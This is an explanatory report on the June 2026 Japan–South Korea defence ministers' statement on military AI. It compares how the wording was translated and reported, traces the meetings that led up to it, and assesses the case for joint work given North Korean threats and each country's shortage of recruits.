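# The June 2026 agreement between Japan and South Korea to cooperate on military AI

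## Military ties between Japan and South Korea before June 2026

On 28 June 2026 Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, met his South Korean counterpart, Ahn Gyu-back, in Seoul. They issued a joint press statement, which set out the two governments' intentions but was not binding like a treaty. They agreed to continue exchanging views on artificial intelligence (AI) and other advanced technology, and planned search and rescue exercises and exchanges between their air forces' aerobatic teams.

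Japan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their defence, host American troops, and lie within range of North Korean missiles. But neither has ever promised to defend the other, and their defence officials have gone long periods with little contact.

### Why the two have no alliance

Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and ruled it as a colony until Japan's defeat in the Second World War in 1945. In the last years of its rule, the colonial government pressed Koreans to take Japanese names and pushed the Korean language out of schools. During the war, Japan conscripted Korean men as soldiers, sent hundreds of thousands of Koreans to work in mines and factories, and forced or tricked Korean women into brothels for its troops. South Korea was founded in the southern half of the divided peninsula in 1948, three years after Japanese rule ended.

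Japan and South Korea established diplomatic relations in 1965, after about fourteen years of intermittent negotiation and despite large protests in South Korea. Their treaty described the agreements under which Japan had annexed Korea as "already null and void", which South Korea could interpret as meaning they had never been valid and Japan as meaning they were no longer valid. In a companion agreement, Japan provided 300 million dollars in grants and 200 million in loans, and both governments declared all claims between the two countries and their peoples settled. They still disagree about which claims this covered. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had worked for them as forced labourers, and Japan's government replied that the 1965 agreement had already settled the matter.

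The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan and South Korea. It signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951, which the present one replaced in 1960, and a mutual defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953, about two months after the armistice that stopped the Korean War. If North Korea attacked the South, the United States would have a treaty duty to act, but Japan would not.

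Japanese law limited how close military ties could become. Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war, and until 2014 Japan's governments interpreted it as forbidding the use of force on another country's behalf, so Tokyo could not have kept a promise to defend South Korea even if South Koreans had wanted one. The government's 2014 reinterpretation allows force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival. This reduced the legal obstacle, but the political one remained. On the eve of the June meeting, The Korea Times, in *Japan's defense chief in Korea for deeper defense ties* (2026), still attributed Seoul's caution to "lingering public unease over direct military ties".

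The two alliances overlap more in practice than in their treaties, because American forces would reinforce South Korea partly from bases in Japan. A war on the peninsula would therefore involve Japanese territory almost at once, which gives Washington a strong reason to want its two allies to get along. According to Japan Today, the present effort to build closer ties began in 2022, with American encouragement. A 2016 agreement, known as GSOMIA, protects the secret information the two militaries exchange. They have no agreement on supplying each other with fuel, food and transport (an ACSA), which Japan wants but South Korea had not accepted by June 2026.

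### The threats they name

North Korea is the main security concern for both countries. It tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017 and has fired missiles over Japan and into the seas around the peninsula. Shortly before the Seoul meeting, its leader, Kim Jong Un, vowed to arm his navy with nuclear weapons and continue missile tests, The Straits Times reported in *South Korea, Japan reaffirm pledge to denuclearise Korean peninsula* (2026). In June the ministers repeated their January commitment to the complete denuclearisation of the peninsula but offered no new way to achieve it.

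Since 2024, North Korea has also sent troops and ammunition to support Russia's war against Ukraine. The South Korean and Japanese governments worry that North Korea will gain military technology or experience of modern warfare from this. In a joint press statement in September 2025, Ahn and Gen Nakatani, Koizumi's predecessor, stressed the need to respond together (Japan Ministry of Defense, *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント*, 2025).

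Chinese activity is a more delicate subject. On 6 December 2025 a Chinese military aircraft directed its radar at aircraft of Japan's Self-Defense Forces. Three days later Chinese and Russian bombers flew together from the East China Sea into the Pacific. Koizumi raised both incidents in a video call with the Philippine defence minister that month, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's summary, *日フィリピン防衛相テレビ会談（結果概要）* (2025). Chinese and Russian bombers flew together again on 27 June 2026, while Koizumi was in South Korea. He called the flight "a clear demonstration of force against Japan" and said that he and Ahn had been able to exchange views and information on such cases promptly, according to the ministry's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Sunday, June 28, 2026* (2026).

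Koizumi was speaking for himself. Neither the statement he had just issued with Ahn nor the one from their January meeting contains the word "China". asiae.co.kr's *South Korea and Japan Hold First Vice Ministerial Security Talks* (2026) describes Japan as more willing than South Korea to follow an American plan for three-way cooperation to deter China as well as North Korea. Seoul has reasons to hold back, since China is its largest trading partner and has more influence over North Korea than anyone else. The purpose both governments will endorse is therefore narrower than Japan's own list of threats, and any joint military work has to serve that narrower purpose.

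### The ministers and their meetings

The governments behind the June statement seemed unlikely partners. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, took office in June 2025 after his predecessor was impeached for briefly declaring martial law. Lee's Democratic Party is more sceptical of military ties with Japan than the other main party, and in 2022, as opposition leader, he had attacked naval exercises with Japan as pro-Japanese. Sanae Takaichi, a conservative who wants a stronger military, became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. The two countries' leaders still kept meeting. *Outcome of 16th ROK-Japan Vice-Ministerial Strategic Dialogue (November 7)* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports three summits between June and the change of government in Tokyo, and a fourth about ten days after it. In January 2026 Takaichi received Lee in Nara, her home prefecture.

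Ahn, a long-serving member of parliament, became defence minister in July 2025, the first civilian in the post for more than sixty years. Koizumi, a son of Junichiro Koizumi, prime minister from 2001 to 2006, joined Takaichi's cabinet as defence minister in October 2025. On 22 September 2026, three months after the Seoul meeting, Lee approved Kang Shin-chul as Ahn's successor, as The Korea Times reported in *Lee approves appointments of finance, defense, land minister nominees* (2026).

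Japan and South Korea had only recently resumed defence exchanges when Koizumi took office. A 2018 dispute over whether a South Korean warship had aimed its radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft had interrupted them, and the two countries' defence ministers agreed on how to prevent another such incident only in June 2024. Nakatani considered visiting Seoul that year but postponed the trip because of the martial law crisis, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan, S. Korea defense ministers agree to boost communication*. He went in September 2025, the first Japanese defence minister to do so in ten years. The contacts between Ahn and Koizumi followed that visit. In the titles of the Japanese summaries, ROK stands for Republic of Korea, South Korea's official name.

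- 1 November 2025, Malaysia: at a gathering of Asian and Pacific defence ministers, the two agreed to carry out what Ahn and Nakatani had decided in September, chiefly regular consultations and exchanges of personnel. They also expressed serious concern about North Korea's weapons and its military cooperation with Russia, as Japan's Ministry of Defense recorded in *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2025).
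- 30 January 2026, Yokosuka: Koizumi received Ahn in his home town, a naval port south of Tokyo. They agreed to visit each other and meet every year, to revive a joint search and rescue exercise, and to have their defence authorities (the ministries and the armed forces under them) discuss advanced technology, AI included. The text is Japan's Ministry of Defense's *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (2026).
- 8 April 2026, video call: in 35 minutes they covered the situation around Iran and North Korean missile launches, and Koizumi thanked Ahn for the South Korean air force's help in transporting Japanese nationals, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense in *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Video Conference* (2026).
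- 30 May 2026, Singapore: during the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference, they agreed to hold the rescue exercise in June and to arrange an early visit by Koizumi to South Korea. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2026) gives the five points of agreement.
- 28 June 2026, Seoul: Koizumi made the return visit that the two had agreed on in Yokosuka, and they issued the statement with which the AI pledge now stands.

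In that last statement, which Japan's Ministry of Defense published under the same title, *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (2026), the ministers called the Seoul meeting their sixth, but the list above has five. The missing one is probably a phone call in December 2025, in which, according to The Korea Times, they agreed to settle a dispute over refuelling South Korea's aerobatic team. If so, the six meetings include two calls, and Ahn and Koizumi had met in person four times in eight months.

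Park (2026), in *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI*, called the June trip the first by a Japanese defence minister for bilateral talks in 11 years. That is true only if Nakatani's visit nine months earlier is excluded, presumably because he came for a conference, the Seoul Defense Dialogue, and met Ahn while there. Koizumi said the two countries' defence ministers had exchanged visits within a single year only twice before, and not for 23 years.

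Two ministers who get on well can achieve a lot in eight months, but whether their cooperation continues after they leave office depends more on the officials below them. The main change at that level came on 7 May 2026, when the foreign and defence ministries of both countries held the fourteenth round of their security policy talks in Seoul. Earlier rounds were between directors-general, the senior officials who run a ministry's departments. This round was the first between vice-ministers, a step that followed from the leaders' January summit. Takehiro Funakoshi and Koji Kano led the Japanese side, and Park Yoon-joo and Lee Doo-hee led the South Korean side.

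They discussed North Korea, the wider region, the Middle East and the direction of each country's defence policy, and agreed to keep meeting regularly at the new level. The summary issued by Japan's Ministry of Defense, *第１４回日韓安全保障対話の開催（結果）* (2026), does not mention AI, but it lists the date of every earlier round. The two governments held nine rounds between June 1998 and December 2009, then four in the next fifteen years. More than five years passed between the ninth round and the tenth, and another five between the eleventh, in March 2018, and the twelfth, in April 2023. According to asiae.co.kr, the talks have stopped and restarted with the state of relations. Because the two sides have so often failed to meet regularly, their promise to do so has some value, but the same history is a reason to be cautious about it. Much of what Ahn and Koizumi agreed in June was also a promise to keep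 talking.

### What military AI is

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from forecasting which spare parts a squadron will need to sorting satellite photographs, steering an unmanned boat or picking out a target for a weapon. Most such systems are built around a model, a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand. Training sets those numbers. For example, a navy that wants a model to recognise ships from the air collects photographs and labels each one as a destroyer, a trawler or a tanker. These are the training data. The training software feeds a photograph into the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times, and engineers then test the model on photographs that were not used in training. The language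 models behind chatbots are at first trained in much the same way, but their task is to predict the next piece of a text, so the text itself provides the labels. Both kinds of model tend to work well on material like their training data and less well on anything else. A model trained to recognise ships only on clear summer days off Yokosuka may fail in winter fog off Incheon, on South Korea's west coast, and the usual remedy is to train it on more pictures taken in fog. Armed forces are reluctant to share such pictures, because a photograph from a patrol aircraft also reveals how good its cameras are.

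## What the two ministers agreed about AI

The statement that Koizumi and Ahn issued on 28 June has six short paragraphs in Japanese, and only two mention AI. In the third, the ministers list discussions on AI between the two defence authorities among recent achievements. The fifth covers future plans for the aerobatic teams, the search and rescue exercise and technology. In the version from Japan's Ministry of Defense, it ends with the two sides agreeing to continue exchanging views on AI and other fields of advanced science and technology.

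On a strict reading of the Japanese sentence, the exchange of views on AI was already established, and the only new part is the other fields, which the ministers did not name.

The Korean version differs slightly. *한일 국방장관 회담* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report published by the South Korean news site Pressian, quotes the ministers as agreeing to pursue or push forward (*chujin*) discussions (*nonui*) between the two countries on fields of technological cooperation such as AI. The Japanese verb is "continue", which shows that talks had already begun, but a Korean reader could not tell that from this sentence alone. "Discussions" is also a little stronger than "exchanging views", since officials usually discuss something in order to reach a decision, but can exchange views without deciding anything. In both languages, the ministers promised to talk. Treaties in two languages usually have a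 clause on which text counts if they differ. This statement has none and hardly needs one, because nobody can enforce it.

### The English versions

There are at least four English versions of the sentence about AI. Koizumi described the agreement to reporters that afternoon, and his ministry published a translation of his remarks. *South Korea, Japan agree to deepen defense ties* (Yu, 2026) gives a machine-assisted translation from the Korean. Park quoted the statement in The Korea Times. Yonhap's English service made its own version, which Malaysia's news agency, Bernama, carried in *S. Korea, Japan Agree To Continue Defence Exchanges, Cooperation, Including In AI* (2026).

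| Source | Wording | What the ministries would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Ministry of Defense (Koizumi's remarks) | "continue exchanging views" | Meet again and tell each other about their work and plans |
| Yu | "pursue bilateral discussions on cooperation" | Talk about what they might do together, without having to do it |
| Park | "continuing discussions on cooperating" | Hold more talks about what they might do together, after those already held |
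| Bernama | "push for greater cooperation" | Try to do more together than they do now |

Yonhap's English version differs from the others. In the Korean sentence, the ministers push forward discussions about cooperation. The English version leaves out the discussions, so the ministers push for cooperation itself. The word "greater" also implies that the two militaries already cooperate on AI and will now do more of it, but neither the Japanese nor the Korean sentence has an equivalent word. Yonhap's own Korean report includes the discussions, so the change occurred between the agency's Korean and English reports.

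A promise to push for greater cooperation is easier to test than a promise to exchange views. Two officials could meet once a year and describe their programmes to each other, and their ministries would have exchanged views as promised. But if the two militaries had done nothing together on AI after a year or two, an observer could fairly ask what had become of the push for cooperation.

Some of the coverage went further still. Park quoted the statement, including the word "discussions", but opened the article by reporting that the two countries would cooperate "in developing" AI for defence. Joint development is a much larger undertaking. The ministries would have to choose a system to build, divide the work and the cost, settle who owns the trained model and who may see the training data, and license the movement of military software between the two countries. The statement contains none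 of this. News On Japan's headline, *Japan and South Korea Agree to Strengthen AI and Training*, is vaguer but leaves a similar impression. The article itself, a summary of a Japanese television report, says only that the ministers welcomed the AI discussions and confirmed a policy of developing cooperation.

### From September 2025 to June 2026

Ahn first agreed to the AI pledge with Nakatani in Seoul on 8 September 2025, during the visit that Park's count of 11 years leaves out.

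The governments' documents count Nakatani's trip as a ministerial visit. His meeting with Ahn is the first item in Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Defense Minister Nakatani’s Visit to the Republic of Korea* (2025), and in January 2026 Ahn and Koizumi referred to the trip as the Japanese minister's visit to South Korea. When Koizumi announced his own trip two days before the Seoul meeting, he described it only as his first visit to South Korea since taking office, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, June 26, 2026* (2026).

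Ahn and Nakatani's agreement was tentative, and nobody had yet been given the job of exploring cooperation. According to the Japanese text from Japan's Ministry of Defense, they would explore the possibility of cooperation in advanced fields such as AI, unmanned systems (aircraft, boats and vehicles with no crew on board) and space. The English wording is similar. The quotation in Space War has them exploring "cooperation opportunities", and Nakatani said afterwards, in remarks that Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) published in English, that the two had concurred on "exploring possible cooperation".

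At their Yokosuka meeting in January 2026, Ahn and Koizumi kept the same three fields and confirmed that their defence authorities would discuss possible cooperation in them. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January 30, 2026* (2026) records Koizumi describing the plan to reporters in nearly the same terms. The step was modest, but officials now had an instruction to hold those discussions.

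News reports in January also went further than the Japanese text. *South Korea, Japan defence ministers agree to upgrade cooperation* (2026), a Reuters story published by ThePrint, reported that the two countries planned to work together in "incorporating" AI and unmanned weapon systems, and attributed this to South Korea's defence ministry. The Japanese text refers to unmanned systems, without the word "weapon", and the term covers camera drones and mine-hunting boats as well as armed aircraft. The text also describes officials discussing whether to cooperate, not a plan to put anything into service.

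In June the ministers reported that the AI discussions had taken place. They did not report any on unmanned systems or space, and they no longer mentioned those two fields by name. These may be the "other" fields in which the ministers now want to exchange views. If so, the officials had started with AI and had yet to discuss most of January's list, though the ministers may simply have wanted a shorter sentence. In January the talks were meant to explore cooperation, but the June sentence in Japanese gives no aim for the exchange of views and no point at which it should produce a result. One missing phrase in a press text is too little evidence of a retreat, but the sentence shows no advance either. Over ten months the ministers moved from wanting to look for possible cooperation, to telling officials to discuss it, to noting that the officials had done so, without announcing that they had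 found any.

### The AI talks between January and June

Neither ministry appears to have published the date, place or agenda of these talks, or the names and ranks of the participants. The talks must have taken place between 30 January, when the ministers ordered them, and 28 June, when the ministers praised them.

The summaries of the vice-ministers' security dialogue on 7 May and the ministers' meeting in Singapore on 30 May do not mention AI. At the Singapore meeting, Ahn and Koizumi welcomed "active" exchanges between their defence authorities since January, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. Those exchanges could have included the AI talks, but the summary of that meeting does not list them.

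The phrase "defence authorities" could include policy officials, procurement engineers and serving officers, so it doesn't identify who attended. Policy officials would probably have compared their ministries' strategies and rules for using AI. Engineers might have compared actual systems, and officers might have asked whether the two navies could use the same software to spot a missing boat. The ministers' description would fit any of these discussions, but it would also fit a single afternoon of slide presentations.

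Jeon (2026), in *South Korea, Japan defense chiefs reaffirm Korean Peninsula denuclearization at Seoul talks*, wrote that the ministers had highlighted "progress" in the discussions on AI cooperation. In the Japanese text, the ministers only express appreciation that discussions took place. Defence ministries often don't publicise meetings between officials, so the lack of a public record doesn't prove that the talks lacked substance, but it does mean that nobody outside the two ministries can check whether there was progress.

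The defence talks were separate from the first working-level meeting on AI between the two countries' foreign ministries, held in Tokyo on 5 February 2026, six days after the defence ministers met in Yokosuka. According to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Shin Dong-min, director of the International Artificial Intelligence Diplomacy Division, represented South Korea, and Akira Kadomoto, director of the Economic Diplomacy Strategy Division, represented Japan. Those divisions deal with diplomacy and economic policy, and their meeting is not evidence of military cooperation. But the announcement gives the date, the city, and both officials' names and positions, which is more than either government has published about the defence talks.

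### Koizumi's point about defence equipment

Koizumi told reporters that he and Ahn had also agreed to discuss cooperation in defence equipment and technology, in view of Japan's changed policy on exporting such equipment. This agreement is not in the joint statement. Koizumi mentioned it after the search and rescue exercise and before AI, but the Japanese statement and the Korean sentence that Yonhap quoted go directly from the exercise to advanced technology. Pressian's report from Yonhap, which draws on what the South Korean ministry released, does not mention the agreement either.

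The ministers may have agreed on it but kept it out of the joint text, perhaps because trading weapons technology with Japan would be harder to defend in South Korea than a rescue exercise. Or Koizumi may have presented something Japan wanted as something both sides had settled. His remarks and the joint text are not enough to tell which happened.

The omission matters for AI because defence equipment and technology cooperation includes sharing military know-how and software. The two countries would need some understanding on such cooperation before they could build a military AI system together or exchange one. Koizumi spoke of the two subjects separately, referring to "discussions" on equipment but "exchanging views" on AI. If the equipment talks go ahead, they could matter more than the exchanges on AI for the prospects of a joint system.

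### What is not in the statement

The AI pledge has no project, budget or timetable. The ministers did not define AI or name a committee or office to carry out the pledge.

The other items in the same sentence are more definite than the one on AI, because a reader can picture what the pilots and ships would do next. The ministers named the two aerobatic teams, Japan's Blue Impulse and South Korea's Black Eagles, and referred to the stopover in Japan that had brought them together. The two navies had carried out their search and rescue exercise three weeks earlier, on 7 June, and the ministers said they wanted to develop it by preparing for a wider range of accidents at sea. However, Yu reported that South Korea's defence ministry had not decided to make the Black Eagles' refuelling stops in Japan a regular arrangement, as the ministry itself pointed out.

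Yonhap, in an English report carried by Bernama, interpreted the aerobatic and rescue items as a likely sign that the two sides preferred to expand non-combat exchanges, because many South Koreans are sensitive about direct military exchanges with Japan. AI fits that pattern less well because it has obvious uses in combat. An exchange of views lets the two sides discuss AI without either minister having to say which uses he has in mind.

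Tokyo does not seem to have presented AI as a large part of the visit. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Defense Minister Koizumi's Visit to the Republic of Korea (Overview)* (2026) lists six events, from laying flowers at the national cemetery to a call on the foreign minister, and does not mention AI, even under the ministers' meeting.

The statement has no timetable, so the main occasion for checking on the pledge is the yearly ministers' meeting agreed in Yokosuka. Officials returned to the subject sooner, on 9 October 2026, when South Korea's vice defence minister, Lee Doo-hee, met his Japanese counterpart, Atsushi Ando, in Tokyo. The two agreed to "push for" defence cooperation and exchanges in AI and unmanned systems, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm cooperation* (2026). This wording again names unmanned systems, and it refers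 to cooperation and exchanges rather than discussions. If the English is accurate, that would be a firmer promise than the one in June. But the article is also from Yonhap, whose English version had turned discussions into cooperation in June, and it mentions no joint project.

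## The case for joint work on military AI

After the Seoul meeting, Koizumi justified defence cooperation by citing the trust between the two ministers and a severe security environment, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. He gave no reason to cooperate on AI in particular. Officials and analysts have made a fuller case, mostly in separate parts. Both countries face a threat from North Korea, and both are running short of soldiers. AI is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy. An AI project should also attract less attention in South Korea than a combat exercise with Japan.

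### Common threats

Senior defence officials from both countries again stressed close cooperation against North Korea when they met in Tokyo in October 2026, The Korea Herald reported. Cooperation is useful in practice because, given their locations, each country can track part of a missile's flight that the other tracks poorly or not at all. Radars in South Korea can detect a North Korean missile soon after launch, while the curve of the earth hides it from radars in Japan until it has climbed. If the missile flies east, Japan's radars have a better view of the end of its flight.

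North Korea also set goals for developing unmanned systems and electronic warfare at a party congress in February 2026, according to *Defense of Japan 2026*, the Japanese Ministry of Defense's annual white paper. Small drones and boats are harder to pick out than missiles because they can look like birds or fishing boats on radar or camera. AI is good at sorting large numbers of such images, provided it has learned from enough examples.

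The case for joint work is weaker when it comes to China and Russia. According to the white paper, Japanese fighters took off 595 times to meet approaching aircraft in the financial year 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026), including 366 times for Chinese aircraft and 214 times for Russian ones. *Japan and South Korea upgrade defence pact*, a Kyodo report in the South China Morning Post, linked the January agreement to threats from both China and North Korea. But the two ministers' joint statements do not name China, so a project that Tokyo justified as a way to watch Chinese ships could lose South Korea's support.

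### Fewer recruits

Japan's forces rely on volunteers and don't get enough of them. In the financial year 2023 they took in 9,959 recruits, 51% of the target, according to Pacific Forum's *Respect without service* (2026). Better pay and living conditions seem to have helped since then. In the financial year 2025 the forces hired 11,177 people, 14.9% more than a year earlier, and about 1,000 fewer people left in mid-career, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026* (2026). But the ministry had planned to hire about 15,000, and the forces still shrank. They had 217,701 people in uniform, 88.1% of the authorised number, according to ministry figures published in June by Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. In the lowest ranks, where most of the young recruits serve, only 57.8% of posts were filled.

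Japan's Ministry of Defense calculated in February 2026 that the number of people in uniform would fall from about 220,000 to about 130,000 by 2045 if recruitment fell in line with the population of 18- to 32-year-olds (*Challenges in Reinforcing the Human Resource Base of the SDF*, 2026). The calculation ignores the effect of better pay, so it is not quite a forecast. Still, the ministry concluded that recruiting and keeping more people would not be enough, and that it had to bring in unmanned systems and automate existing equipment. Brookings' *Promoting Labor-Saving and Unmanned Capabilities in the Air Self-Defense Force* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. By December 2026 the ministry had drafted a plan to cut the authorised size of the ground force by 10,000, to 139,000, over ten years and to use AI to make it more efficient, according to *Japan to Cut GSDF Personnel by 10,000 in 10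 Years* (2026).

South Korea conscripts its young men, so its low birth rate leads directly to a shortage of troops. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) reports that the number of 20-year-old men eligible to serve fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and that the defence ministry expects 120,000 in 2043. Men who will be 20 in 2043 were born around 2023, so policy can now do little to raise that number. The armed forces shrank to about 450,000 in 2025, eight years earlier than the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state-funded research body, had projected. The institute expects fewer than 400,000 in 2038 if conscription stays as it is (Yi, 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). To rely less on conscripts, the ministry plans to recruit 50,000 highly skilled non-commissioned officers to operate advanced weapons, and to raise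 the share of career personnel from 40% to 63% by 2040.

Both militaries want AI because they are short of personnel, but that alone is not a reason to work on it together. A navy that is short of sailors can buy or build unmanned boats on its own. The shortage supports joint work only if the two militaries need similar systems.

### Japan's programmes

Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. It lists seven uses: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analysing intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity and office work.

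Japan's defense ministry requested about 8.9 trillion yen ($55.6 billion) for the financial year 2027 in a budget request published in August 2026, Yamaguchi (2026) reported. Much of the AI in the request is for commanders. The request covers a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, which directs all three services, as well as a new AI platform called AI Orchestrator and a larger Defense Cloud, according to Janes. Xinhua's *Japan's defense ministry to request record-high budget for FY2027* (2026), citing Kyodo, reported that the AI would analyse large amounts of data to help identify targets and speed up decisions.

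Japan's main unmanned project is a coastal defence system called SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense). Japan's Ministry of Defense wants to have it in place in the financial year 2027, and the 2026 budget provides 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems (Ministry of Defense, 2026). The white paper shows ten kinds of air, surface and underwater craft. Some of the aircraft would circle over distant seas to find, identify and strike enemy ships. Others would protect radar sites from drones, and small underwater vehicles would gather intelligence around remote islands.

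SHIELD would do little to reduce staffing if every craft needed its own pilot. The 2026 budget therefore includes $14.1 million for tests of controlling many unmanned craft of different types at once, according to Naval News' *Japan Approves Record Defense Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). That sum is a better guide to Japan's spending on AI than the 100.1 billion yen budgeted for SHIELD, most of which may go to airframes, engines and boats.

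The ministry has larger plans beyond SHIELD. With its 2027 budget request, it said it wanted to use unmanned systems more than any other organisation in the world, and asked for 292.2 billion yen for 17 SeaGuardian patrol drones, according to Shephard Media's *Japan’s FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*. In September, Kyodo reported that the ministry was considering a target of about 52,000 unmanned systems over five years. *Japan’s reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who doubted that Japan could pay for them.

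### South Korea's programmes

South Korea set up a Drone Operations Command in September 2023 and opened a Defense AI Center in April 2024 within the Agency for Defense Development, the state body that designs many of its weapons. In January 2026 a panel advising the defence ministry recommended abolishing the drone command. The ministry still plans to have about 30 times as many drones by 2040, including unmanned boats, submarines and aircraft that fly alongside fighters, according to *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (송, 2026), a report on the South Korean news site iNews24. The ministry has published neither the current number nor the target, so outsiders cannot tell how many drones that means.

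The ministry's nearer targets are easier to check. It wants more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030, and it is developing swarms that AI would coordinate. It also wants to deploy K-LUCAS before 2030. This long-range drone destroys itself when it attacks air defences and other distant targets. In 2026 the ministry budgeted 33 billion won for 11,265 commercial training drones, as part of a plan to teach every soldier to fly one.

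The surveillance programme shows most clearly how AI could replace people. About 22,000 soldiers guard the outposts south of the border with North Korea. Ahn set a goal of reducing them to about 6,000 by around 2040, after reviews at each stage, 송 reported. Soldiers now watch the fence continuously. Under the plan, AI would look for anything unusual in images from the border, and mobile troops would respond to its alerts. The system would have to detect intruders reliably without raising so many false alarms, over deer for example, that responding to them exhausted a force of 6,000.

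The South Korean army has also commissioned a study of AI that would predict when equipment needs repair and manage maintenance records, as part of its ArmyTiger modernisation programme, according to Anadolu's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor*.

Japan and South Korea are both short of recruits, but their plans overlap only in part. Japan has no land border, and its largest unmanned projects are for defending coasts and islands, while much of South Korea's effort goes into a fortified land border. They have most in common at sea, where both want unmanned craft and have large areas to watch with fewer sailors. Their plans overlap to a lesser extent in maintenance and in aircraft that accompany fighters.

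### Shared costs and a less sensitive subject

Where the two countries' needs overlap, supporters can argue that sharing saves more on AI than on most military equipment. Two navies that design a frigate together still have to pay for the steel and engines of every ship. Most of the cost of an AI model comes before anyone uses it, when engineers collect and label the data, then train and test the model. Sending ships and aircraft to sea to record the right objects in the right weather can be a large part of that cost. A second navy could then use the model for little more than the cost of adapting and testing it. The saving disappears if adapting the model takes nearly as much work as starting again, or if officials spend years negotiating who owns what.

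Japan's government already argues that countries can share the costs of military equipment. In the white paper, Koizumi wrote that countries with the same equipment can share production and maintenance and support each other. Japan's Ministry of Defense also describes the fighter that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy as a way to share costs and risks, though neither passage is about South Korea.

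Analysts have suggested ways to choose a subject for cooperation that both publics might accept. Kushida (2025), in *How Technology Cooperation Can Help Japan and South Korea Seize the Moment*, argued that technology cooperation could work particularly well if the two governments discussed it as a solution to specific social problems they share. Kushida was writing about technology in general, but both countries have a shortage of young people, and an AI maintenance model that helped make up for a shortage of mechanics would fit the argument. *Japan's F-2 Fighter and the Challenge of Co-Developing Defense Capabilities*, published by The Geopolitics, is closer to military AI. It proposes that the two countries concentrate on shared sensors, tracking radars and software rather than interceptor missiles, and suggests maritime surveillance drones and autonomous anti-submarine craft as projects.

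Joint work on software also has the advantage of being hard to see, since engineers can compare test results without a Japanese warship entering a Korean port. But the article's list includes fire-control software, which aims weapons, and an autonomous craft that hunts submarines is also a sensitive subject. AI is less sensitive than a combat exercise only if the ministries choose uses such as rescue or maintenance, and other uses would help more against North Korea.

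### From exchanging views to linked systems

Joint work could take at least five forms, each more demanding than the one before. The ministers have promised only the first.

In an exchange of views, officials and officers describe their plans, purchases and mistakes to each other. They need to share only documents and presentations, which need not be secret. Both countries would benefit modestly. Japan, which wants to control many drones at once, could ask what went wrong when South Korea trained large numbers of soldiers to fly them. South Korea could ask which decisions Japan's joint command expects AI to support, and what its officers do when they disagree with the software.

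Japan and South Korea could develop common methods for testing military AI. A manufacturer might advertise a camera system that detects 90% of small boats, but that figure means little unless the buyer knows how small the boats were, how far away, in what weather, and how many false alarms the system raised. The two militaries could agree on definitions, test conditions and scoring, then run the tests at home on their own data and exchange the results without sharing the recordings. The results would reveal something about how well each military's systems work, but they would also let each compare its systems with the other's and judge how far to trust the other's alerts. Test methods also cost little to write and can outlast any one system.

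**Sharing training data** would give each military labelled examples, such as photographs, radar returns or underwater sound, that it could not easily collect itself. A navy may have only a few good recordings of a particular submarine, and its neighbour may have others from a different angle or season.

Simply combining the two navies' data might not help, because a model trained on one navy's sensors can fail on another's. A model learns whatever patterns help it predict the labels, including patterns that come from the equipment. Sonars, which detect underwater objects by sound, differ between navies in their microphones, filters and sampling rates, and the ships that carry them make different noises. Sound also travels differently in the shallow water off South Korea's west coast, where it bounces repeatedly between the surface and the seabed, than in the deep Pacific off Japan. The same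 submarine can therefore produce two quite different recordings, and a model that has learned only one of them may treat the other as background noise.

The false alarm rate also changes. Engineers usually choose how confident a model must be before it raises an alert. A setting that gives false alarms 2% of the time on one navy's sonar could give many more on the other's, because the ordinary background noise differs from what the model was trained on.

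Engineers can reduce these problems by converting the recordings to a common format, retraining the model on some of the second navy's data and testing it again. To do this properly, they need to know how each sensor works and what its settings were during the recording. This is the information a navy most wants to keep secret, since an enemy could use it to work out what the sensor cannot detect. Each side could instead train the model on its own recordings and exchange only the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. This exposes less, but specialists can sometimes recover details of the training data from a model.

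Search and rescue would be a safer start. During a joint exercise, both navies could film life rafts and floating dummies with ordinary commercial cameras, in daylight and at night, and pool the footage. It would reveal very little sensitive information, and both navies could use it because a person in the water looks much the same to each.

In joint research, engineers from both countries would work on one problem with a shared budget and build a prototype. They would exchange code, designs and unpublished results, and the governments would have to settle who owns the product and who may sell it. The two countries could share the fixed costs, and one side could supply skills the other lacks. Japan has such projects with several countries, but the white paper's overview of them, dated 30 June 2026, shows none with South Korea.

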